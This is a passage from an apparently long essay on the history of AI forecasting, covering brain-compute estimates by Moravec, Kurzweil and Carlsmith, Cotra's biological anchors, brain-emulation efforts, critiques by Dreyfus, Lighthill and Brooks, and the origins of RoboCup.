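| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 220,000 |
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 22,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2,200 |
| Kurzweil, matching abilities | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 220 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 22 |
| Kurzweil, copying a person | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 0.2 |
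| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

A tenth of an H100 chip would match the brain's speed by Moravec's estimate, and ten chips would by Kurzweil's. The hardware also needs enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that would take 1,250 chips. Kurzweil's estimate of what a person functionally remembers is much lower, at 10¹³ bits, which would fit on sixteen chips.

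### The dates

Moravec's first date depended on someone funding a large project. In 1974 he proposed connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which he thought would take ten years and a few billion dollars, but nobody paid for it. At the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the 1980s he had stopped counting on a special project and asked when ordinary buyers would be able to afford the hardware. He predicted then that 10¹³ operations per second would be available for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second before 2030.

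That last prediction came true early. By the early 2020s, a home computer with a good graphics card could perform about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second. Moravec was right about the event and the date, and partly right about the reason. Miniaturisation did continue for decades after experts warned in major newspapers that it was about to stop. But he expected chips to rely increasingly on components that exploit quantum interference. Manufacturers instead kept improving conventional transistors and put thousands of arithmetic units on a chip to work in parallel.

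In a 1993 essay, reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the same curve to predict that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still considered the range reasonable.

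Vinge's event is broader than a machine that outthinks people, because it could also come about through computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The first half of his prediction has held, since no such event happened before 2005, and the second half is not yet due. Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside his range, which implies a low probability but not a specific one, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

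Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop where experts disagreed widely about the first step of the method. Most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected single neurons do far more than people assumed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

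Kurzweil gave the most dates. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed by around 2020, and software to reproduce the brain's abilities about a decade later. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as basing the hardware date on the semiconductor industry's projections. He was much too optimistic about the price. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted. Gaming graphics cards offered more computing power per dollar but still fell far short.

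Kurzweil had argued that such errors hardly matter. If his estimate for the brain was too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. That assumes computing per dollar doubles about every ten months. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil cited a 75-quadrillionfold increase over 81 years, or 56 doublings, one every seventeen months. At that rate, a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by more than fourteen years.

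In the same interview, Kurzweil recalled having assumed that human abilities require "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10¹². His 2005 book used a figure ten thousand times higher. The lower figure may have been a slip of the tongue, but whether his curve has reached the level of the human brain depends on which estimate is used.

### Kurzweil's 2045 and 2029

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, which he defined as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", comes from a longer calculation. He assumed that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second and that the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform

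(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ operations per second.

Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so the new machines would have a billion times the computing power of humanity.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument, questions why the threshold is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. By Kurzweil's figures, each year's new hardware would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not be disruptive enough. AI Impacts also notes that he compares only the machines built in one year, not all the machines in use, with all the people alive. This second objection matters less because computers last only a few years.

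The larger problem is the growth rate. Kurzweil believed that progress would keep accelerating. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which requires a doubling about every five months. If the amount $1,000 buys instead keeps doubling every seventeen months, going from today's roughly 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ will take forty doublings, or about 58 years, which moves the date to the 2080s.

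Spending has partly made up for slower chips. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has installed AI computing equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The installed total is about 1.5 × 10²² operations per second, or 1.5 million brains by Kurzweil's measure. If it also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will match his figure for all of humanity in about 2036, only a few years after he expected. Few people would expect ten more years of such growth, since electricity supply and factories would have to keep up.

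Kurzweil's date for human-level machine intelligence is 2029, but he has predicted more than one event for that date. In 2005 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". TWiT, a technology podcast network, quotes a more demanding definition, the ability to do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". A machine could pass a conversation test without meeting either of the other standards. The date has also moved at least once. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test around 2020.

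The conversation test at least has a success criterion. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who thinks no computer will pass by 2029. The judges interview each candidate for two hours, compared with five or fifteen minutes in Jones and Bergen's experiments. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

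### Kurzweil's wider record

Kurzweil cites his own record as a reason to trust these dates. He told TWiT that he made 147 predictions in 1999 about the year 2009, and that 86 per cent were correct "within one year". *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. One check of the same forecasts found that about half were right, which is respectable for predictions made ten years ahead.

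His forecasts for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, and about half of their verdicts were "false", while about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". They unanimously judged that five predictions had failed, including routine phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing simulation of touch. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

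These grades are rough. The volunteers came from an online forum, and some predictions were too vague to judge. Several others concerned closely related inventions, so one mistake about virtual reality counted many times. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* mainly criticizes his predictions for being vague. Still, the gap between 86 per cent and the outside assessments is too large for strict marking to explain, and the fall in accuracy from the 2009 predictions to the 2019 ones is a reason to give his later dates less weight.

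The dates given by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil agree, but the forecasts are not independent. Kurzweil used Moravec's retina calculation, and Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one large collection came from three clusters of people, one of them a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s.

### Where the program comes from

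Engineers might build hardware as powerful as the brain but never learn to program it, which Vinge considered the strongest argument against his own prediction. He half-seriously proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, a computer a thousand times faster brings one fixed step of improvement, and a second step of the same size needs a computer a million times faster than the original. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only steady progress in what machines can do. Vinge therefore expected machine intelligence to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

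Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. He told Forbes in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a few dozen regions. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect effective models of most of the brain within two decades. By 2025 no such models existed. The leading AI systems owe little to brain scans, so even if Kurzweil wins his bet, he will have been wrong about where the software would come from.

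Moravec replied that cheap computing lets machines learn their programs. Carlsmith quotes his view that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". As evidence, Moravec pointed to AI's long run of disappointing results. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1950s the field's few research centres had the largest computers of the day. By the 1980s there were many more groups with smaller budgets, and they bought cheaper computers of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and robots began to drive long distances on roads.

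Reading machines went through the same change. At 10 MIPS, engineers wrote detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything that way. Moravec thought the brain must work in a similar way, because the human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify how 100 billion neurons connect.

This history shows that too little computing can hold a field back, but not that enough computing will always produce the missing program. Moravec also had no examples beyond about 10,000 MIPS. But his description of how machines would learn was remarkably good. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in a robot, to work through huge sets of examples, and the makers to copy the results into every machine they sold. Meta similarly trained LLaMa-3.1-405B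 on about 16,000 H100s, and a compressed version runs on eight.

### From running a brain to training one

If the program has to be learned, a forecaster should look for the date when somebody can afford to train it, rather than the date when hardware matches the brain. A trained system may need only as much computing as a brain, but training means running it over and over. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

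Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that question in a 2020 draft report. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast became known as the "biological anchors" model because it uses biology to guess how much training a machine needs.

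The smallest anchor is a human upbringing. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or thirty-two years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

A thousand H100s at full speed would do that in under twelve days. The largest anchor is evolution, which shaped the brain a child is born with. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ operations. All the AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, running at a combined 1.5 × 10²² operations per second, would need about 200 billion years to do as many.

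Cotra also made estimates between these extremes, based on how much data neural networks of a given size need. These estimates depend heavily on how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, because each round of feedback takes more computation when tasks are longer. She weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, which gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

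The upbringing anchor has since proved too low, at least for the methods in use. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word, so LLaMa-3.1-405B needed

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or thirty-six times the anchor, and it was not a match for an educated adult. Cotra had expected this and gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight. Her assumption about algorithms erred in the other direction. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. A study that Epoch AI published in 2024 estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months.

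Cotra later moved her date earlier. In August 2022 she put the 50 per cent point at about 2040, partly because she now thought a system that could automate AI research would be enough, and partly because she had become more confident in kinds of training that need less computing power. In a discussion published in late 2023, her middle estimate was about 2036 for systems able to do nearly all the jobs that people can do remotely. The event being forecast had also changed, so not all of the fourteen-year shift reflects faster progress. The revisions also show how much the model depends on judgement. The anchors span seventeen powers of ten, and the answer comes largely from the weights the forecaster gives them.

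### Building the brain itself

Some researchers tried to build a brain instead of waiting for computing power to grow. In the early 1990s Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist at the ATR laboratory in Japan, announced that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and he put the date in the titles of his papers. His neurons were simple units on a grid, and connections grew from cell to cell according to rules. A program would produce many random networks, keep those that did a task best, vary them and repeat. De Garis and his collaborators designed a special computer for networks of about 75 million neurons and planned to use it to control a robot kitten. He left for Starlab, a research company in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001. He never built the billion-neuron brain, which would have had about a hundredth as many neurons as a human brain.

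The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to copy real neurons in detail. At a conference in Oxford in 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project in Switzerland produced a detailed simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex in 2015, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without doing so.

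Markram's promise also shaped the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and the new leaders concentrated on brain atlases, medical research and shared computing tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, having failed to simulate a human brain by the promised date. Researchers still use its atlases and digital platform, and doctors have tested its personalised brain models in planning epilepsy surgery.

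Brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a particular brain from a map of its neurons and connections, has gone furthest with insects. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A simulation using that map and very simple model neurons correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, though separate software controlled much of the body's movement.

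Mammal brains are much harder to map. A map published in 2025 covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, contains about 500 million synapses and took up around 1,600 terabytes of data. The human brain is about 1.5 million cubic millimetres, so a map at the same resolution would need over two billion terabytes. Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out the strengths of many connections and how they change as an animal learns.

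In November 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They estimated much of the wiring statistically because nobody has mapped it all. Fugaku is faster than the top of Carlsmith's range for a human brain, but it took about half a minute to simulate one second of the cortex's activity.

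## The case for doubt: far off, or not on this path

People who base forecasts on computing power assume that somebody will eventually find the right program. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could ever run such a program, because he thought most human skill does not consist of following rules. Other doubters accept that machines could match people but expect it to take far longer than enthusiasts say. Of these, the roboticist Rodney Brooks is the easiest to check, because he published a long list of dated predictions in 2018 and has publicly scored it every year since.

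### Noticing and counting out

Dreyfus's brother worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

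Dreyfus found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in almost every area he examined. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years, but no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Researchers defended such work as progress toward the goal, and Dreyfus answered that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon.

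Dreyfus based his main argument on a chess player who was thinking aloud. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through the possible moves, a process Dreyfus called "counting out". Players examine fewer than a hundred positions before a move, too few to find the undefended rook by counting. He thought the whole arrangement of the board draws their attention to it. Programs could only count, so they did well at simple games and badly at games where the possibilities multiply.

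Dreyfus also doubted that a programmer could define what the player notices. An attacked piece may be in danger, but that depends on what defends it, what the capture would expose and who is ahead, and some of those judgements depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the idea of danger only as precise as the move requires, but Dreyfus thought a computer needed exact definitions from the start, and those definitions would be circular. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* he extended the argument to expertise in general. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he traced expertise to informal and unconscious processes. If he was right, experts don't use rules, and programmers could interview them for years without obtaining any.

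The best reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, who complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus put draughts among the games a computer could master and chess among those it mostly could not. To Papert, the difference was that a draughts position allows about seven legal moves and a chess position about thirty. He asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail.

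Dreyfus had written that no program could play "even amateur chess", and he liked to tell how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had stated a fact about 1965, not a prediction. That is true of the sentence about chess, but the same paper concluded that "the boundary is near" for digital computers. Papert pointed out that if the boundary lay beyond Greenblatt's program, it also lay beyond most human players.

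Dreyfus gave no dates, so only the events he predicted and his reasons can be checked. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 2*, judged that he was often right, and for the right reasons, when most experts disagreed with him. Chess programs remained far below the champions for decades, and computers struggled with ambiguous language. But Armstrong and his colleagues faulted him for pushing his conclusions to extremes. Deep Blue is the clearest counterexample, since it beat Kasparov with very little that resembles noticing, and Papert was right to ask about bigger computers.

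### Lighthill's explosion

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, a difficulty Turing had noticed in 1950. Lighthill's more original argument was that the programs that had coped with it worked because their programmers had supplied detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. Knowledge of chess openings does not help a robot cross a room, so a collection of such successes would never add up to a general method.

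Lighthill debated John McCarthy, Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory on television that year, and argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. The research council then cut its support for AI at most British universities.

He set no date for anything a machine might do, so he should be judged on his reasoning. It explained the programs he surveyed well. But his pessimism about general methods depended on people having to supply the knowledge by hand, and Go programs later acquired it another way.

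### A hundred years for Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Dreyfus had classed Go with chess as a game that computers could handle only to a small extent. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years, perhaps longer, to beat people at Go.

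He had good grounds for saying so. A Go position allows about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead for each side means examining

250⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ positions,

which would have taken a machine with Deep Blue's speed about 2,400 years instead of the three hours it needed for chess. Skipping bad moves could in the best case cut this to under a minute, but then the program had to score the positions it reached. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a group's survival can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Strong players often say that a position looks good without being able to explain why, and nobody could turn that into a formula.

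By 2014 the best Go programs could beat professionals who gave them a head start of four stones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take ten years, though he did not like making predictions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

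AlphaGo used neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted by training. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, so that it learned to predict the next move. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo mainly searched moves that the first network rated as promising. If a program considers only five moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 5⁸, or about 390,000, positions. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

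Hut predicted a wait of a hundred years and Coulom predicted ten, but the actual waits were nineteen and two, so both overestimated about fivefold. Simon and Newell had underestimated the wait for a chess champion about fourfold. Hut and Coulom were right about why Go was hard, and Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but neither could have known how well a new method would work.

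AlphaGo also supports half of Dreyfus's argument. It played well because it picked out the promising part of the board before it started counting, which is what he said good players do. But it ran on digital computers, which counts against the other half. In a university lecture, *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperform people in all but problem solving. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 make even that exception doubtful.

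### One good performance

Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He set out his main objections to AI forecasts in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) and returned to one of them in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it can do everything else that a person who performed that task could do. Someone who drives well across a city can usually also understand a police officer's gestures or guess why a crowd has gathered, but a car that drives itself equally well may be unable to do either. AI's founders made this mistake when they took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

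The missing abilities matter because a great many kinds of events can happen on roads and in homes, unlike on a chessboard, even though each is unlikely on a given day. Brooks lists blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. People deal with strange events by using what they know about the rest of life. A machine without that general knowledge needs training for each kind of event, and finding them all takes decades.

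Even a machine that works takes time to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, written in August 2026, Brooks allowed ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid demonstration, twenty or more for software to come into wide use, longer for hardware, and over fifty for a technology to reshape the economy. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Nearly forty years later, Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

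Chatbots are an exception to Brooks's rule for software. ChatGPT gained roughly a hundred million users within months of its release, because people could reach it through browsers and phones they already had. Brooks could fairly answer that trying a chatbot is different from reorganising a business around it. Slow adoption matters for predictions about jobs, taxis and household robots, but not for predictions of when a machine will first match the brain, since a single machine in a laboratory would be enough.

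### Thirty-two years of dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) published dozens of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. In his notation, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some predictions have a window with both a NET and a BY date.

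He explained that he based his dates on how developed each technology was. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If something similar was already widely used and needed only gradual improvement, it might arrive fairly soon, provided people wanted it.

The table compares Brooks's own verdicts with what the original wording supports. The verdicts come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (both Brooks, 2026).

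| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Verdict on the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Right | Right, unless four-legged robots count |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Not yet due |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Not yet due, almost certainly right |
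| Driverless taxis in one major city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | NET 2032 | Looks fulfilled, but not as promised | Disputed |
| Agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Disputed |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably right |

Brooks's prediction about home robots is one of his better ones. In January 2026 he found no demonstration of a household robot that could deal with clutter and even a single step. He excludes small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children and useless in a house. That is sensible if the aim is a product, but his 2018 prediction was only about a robot that could find its way around.

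His prediction about the "next big thing" after deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, is harder to judge. Brooks expected the successor to be something researchers had already published on. He now counts large language models, which became the centre of attention in 2023, as that successor. The key paper on their design did appear in 2017, as he expected. But Brooks acknowledges that language models are deep neural networks, so they are hardly "beyond" deep learning. He admits that he was lucky with the date and did not foresee what the invention would be. In January 2023 he was still telling the *Los Angeles Times* that people were "completely misjudging" ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023).

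Brooks had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to report that the era of deep learning was over. *MIT Technology Review* suggested in 2019 that it might be coming to an end, so his prediction about the press was arguably right, although the magazine was wrong about the technology. A reader named Yann had warned Brooks in a comment on the original post that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would move on to something else.

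Brooks judges himself too strictly on conversational agents. He wrote in January 2026 that chatbots still lacked lasting memory, but in 2024 OpenAI had begun letting ChatGPT remember earlier conversations.

### Why "no earlier than" is easier

A NET prediction comes true if the event happens late or never happens. A BY prediction comes true only if somebody succeeds in time. Suppose that an invention has a chance *h* of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is

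(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is 2 per cent, an eight-year NET prediction has an 85 per cent chance of being right, and a BY prediction for the same date has a 15 per cent chance. A sceptic who knew nothing about a hundred such inventions could therefore give each one a NET date eight years away and be right about 85 times. One commenter on Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study made a similar objection to Dreyfus, comparing him to a program that always gives the most common answer. Adding conditions makes a NET prediction safer, because a robot that handles steps, clutter and narrow passages will arrive no sooner than one that handles only steps.

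A NET prediction can also count as right when its date is far too early. Brooks wrote that electric cars would make up 30 per cent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent. He marks the prediction as right but, in the same passage, calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He writes that his NET dates of 2030 and 2035 for home-robot products are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated such a robot. Under his notation, the lack of progress makes those predictions safer. He evidently also thinks of the dates as rough estimates of when things will happen, and many of those estimates are too early.

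Still, a safe prediction can be worth making if influential people believe the opposite. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. Anyone who planned a business or a city around his dates would have done much better than someone who believed the executives.

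### Early calls and changing definitions

In July 2026 Brooks scored seven of his predictions before they were due. Six were NET predictions, and he scored them all as right. The seventh was a BY prediction that space companies would be taking tourists on short flights more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic. Seven cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

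He has good reasons for declaring these predictions correct early. Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. In elderly care, eight of the ten years had passed and nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks, such as helping a person out of bed. But a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 can be proved right only when 2028 begins. Until then, declaring it correct is another forecast that events could overtake, as they overtook Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess within two years.

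The more serious dispute is over what counts as driverless. By January 2025 San Francisco had a taxi service that "looks and feels like" the one Brooks did not expect before 2032. He does not accept that it refutes his prediction, because people help the cars remotely. Waymo's staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and the company pays other people to close doors that passengers leave open. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

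The remote helpers matter to anyone who expected driverless taxis to remove the cost of labour, but the 2018 entry did not rule them out. In the same post, Brooks called Waymo's empty cars in Arizona "actual unoccupied cars" and repeated a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars", which suggests that his criterion then was an empty driver's seat. He has a better defence in the wording about pick-up and drop-off points. He reported in August 2026 that a Waymo would not take him to his house, even after he spent twenty minutes on the line to customer support.

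Brooks predicted in 2018 that he would have to argue with people who claimed that events he expected to come late had already happened. He was right about that, but it doesn't show that he is right in each argument. Brooks (2025) introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that appear to have happened but differ from what companies promised. The category is useful for describing the technology but too generous for scoring predictions, because the forecaster decides after the event what everyone had been promised. For the fifty cities, he relaxed the rule and agreed to count cars with remote helpers, though this hardly affects the answer.

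### What learning changed

Dreyfus was right that people cannot write down most of what they know, but wrong to conclude that a digital computer cannot acquire it. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a new type of computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took this to mean a machine that was not digital. Neural networks fit Shannon's description and run on digital chips. Every step they compute is exact arithmetic, but no step has to correspond to a rule about danger in chess or the meaning of a word.

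Dreyfus argued that a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. A language model avoids this circle by working in steps. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adjusts the lists based on other words in the passage, and repeats this through dozens of layers. "Bank" can begin as a mixture of its meanings and move toward the river or the money as the model takes in more context. Nobody has to define either meaning in advance, because training has set the size of each adjustment.

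Brooks knew neural networks well in 2018 but underestimated them. He wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate tasks, and that researchers were "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence and physical ability. He admitted that he had made up the percentage. Five years later a single language model could translate, write programs and answer law exam questions. The prediction about point solutions was probably his largest mistake, but it does not appear on his scorecard because he gave it no date.

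In 2024 he wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", and that people who believed otherwise would badly misjudge how well the technology would work. That is a fair test, but his own view fails it, because someone who believed him would not have expected AI systems to prove major open theorems in 2026. He may be right if he means only that models do not reason as people do, but that would not help anyone predict what models can achieve.

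His doubts about robots have held up much better. AlphaGo learned from millions of recorded positions, and language models learned from trillions of words. Brooks argues that companies training robot hands are collecting the wrong data, because their methods leave out the forces a hand feels and must control. If he is right, robots will not become dexterous just by learning from more of the same data.

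## Why RoboCup set a fifty-year goal

In the 1980s Brooks criticized the usual way of building robots, in which one program turned camera images into symbols, a second reasoned about the symbols to make a plan, and a third moved the motors. He thought this division would not scale up to harder tasks. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, agreed with the criticism but not with Brooks's proposal to give up reasoning and internal models of the world. He looked for tasks that would force researchers to combine seeing, thinking and moving, and in 1992 he chose football as one of them.

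### Vancouver and Tokyo

In *On Seeing Robots*, Mackworth (1993) listed the assumptions behind the older approach, which he called the "Omniscient Fortune Teller Assumptions". They include the assumptions that a robot knows everything relevant to its task, that nothing else acts in its world, that it can predict the effects of each action, and that actions happen one at a time. If they held, a robot could look around once, plan its movements, and carry them out with its camera off. Football violates these assumptions because opponents interfere, nobody can predict exactly where a kicked ball will go, and players run while the ball is still moving.

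Mackworth's laboratory built its first players from radio-controlled cars. A computer off the field tracked each car 60 times a second and sent commands 50 times a second. One car drove to the ball and shot while another guarded the goal. In *Can Situated Robots Play Soccer?*, Sahota and Mackworth (1994) proposed football as a common task for AI and robotics, two fields whose specialists had little contact with one another. Mackworth's 1993 paper gave no date for success and did not mention playing against people.

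A Japanese group had the same idea independently. According to RoboCup's own history, the competition grew out of an October 1992 workshop in Tokyo on grand challenges for AI. The researchers studied whether a robot football project was technically and financially feasible, drafted rules and built prototypes. In June 1993 Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to launch a competition, the Robot J-League, named after Japan's new professional league. Within a month so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the group renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup.

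In August 1995, at an AI conference in Montreal, the organisers announced that the first tournament would take place two years later, which gave teams time to build robots and find money. They held a trial event in Osaka in November 1996, with eight teams playing in simulation. More than 40 teams, some with real robots and some with simulated ones, came to the first full tournament in Nagoya in August 1997.

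### From mid-century to 2050

RoboCup's founders first described their goal without a fifty-year deadline. In *RoboCup*, a paper about the 1997 competition, Kitano, Asada and colleagues wanted robots that could beat Brazil, then the world champions, and expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". A humanoid team seemed impossible with the technology of the day, so they planned only demonstrations for humanoids. The organisers' greeting to visitors at Nagoya (RoboCup, 1997) described a landmark project for the 21st century, also without a deadline.

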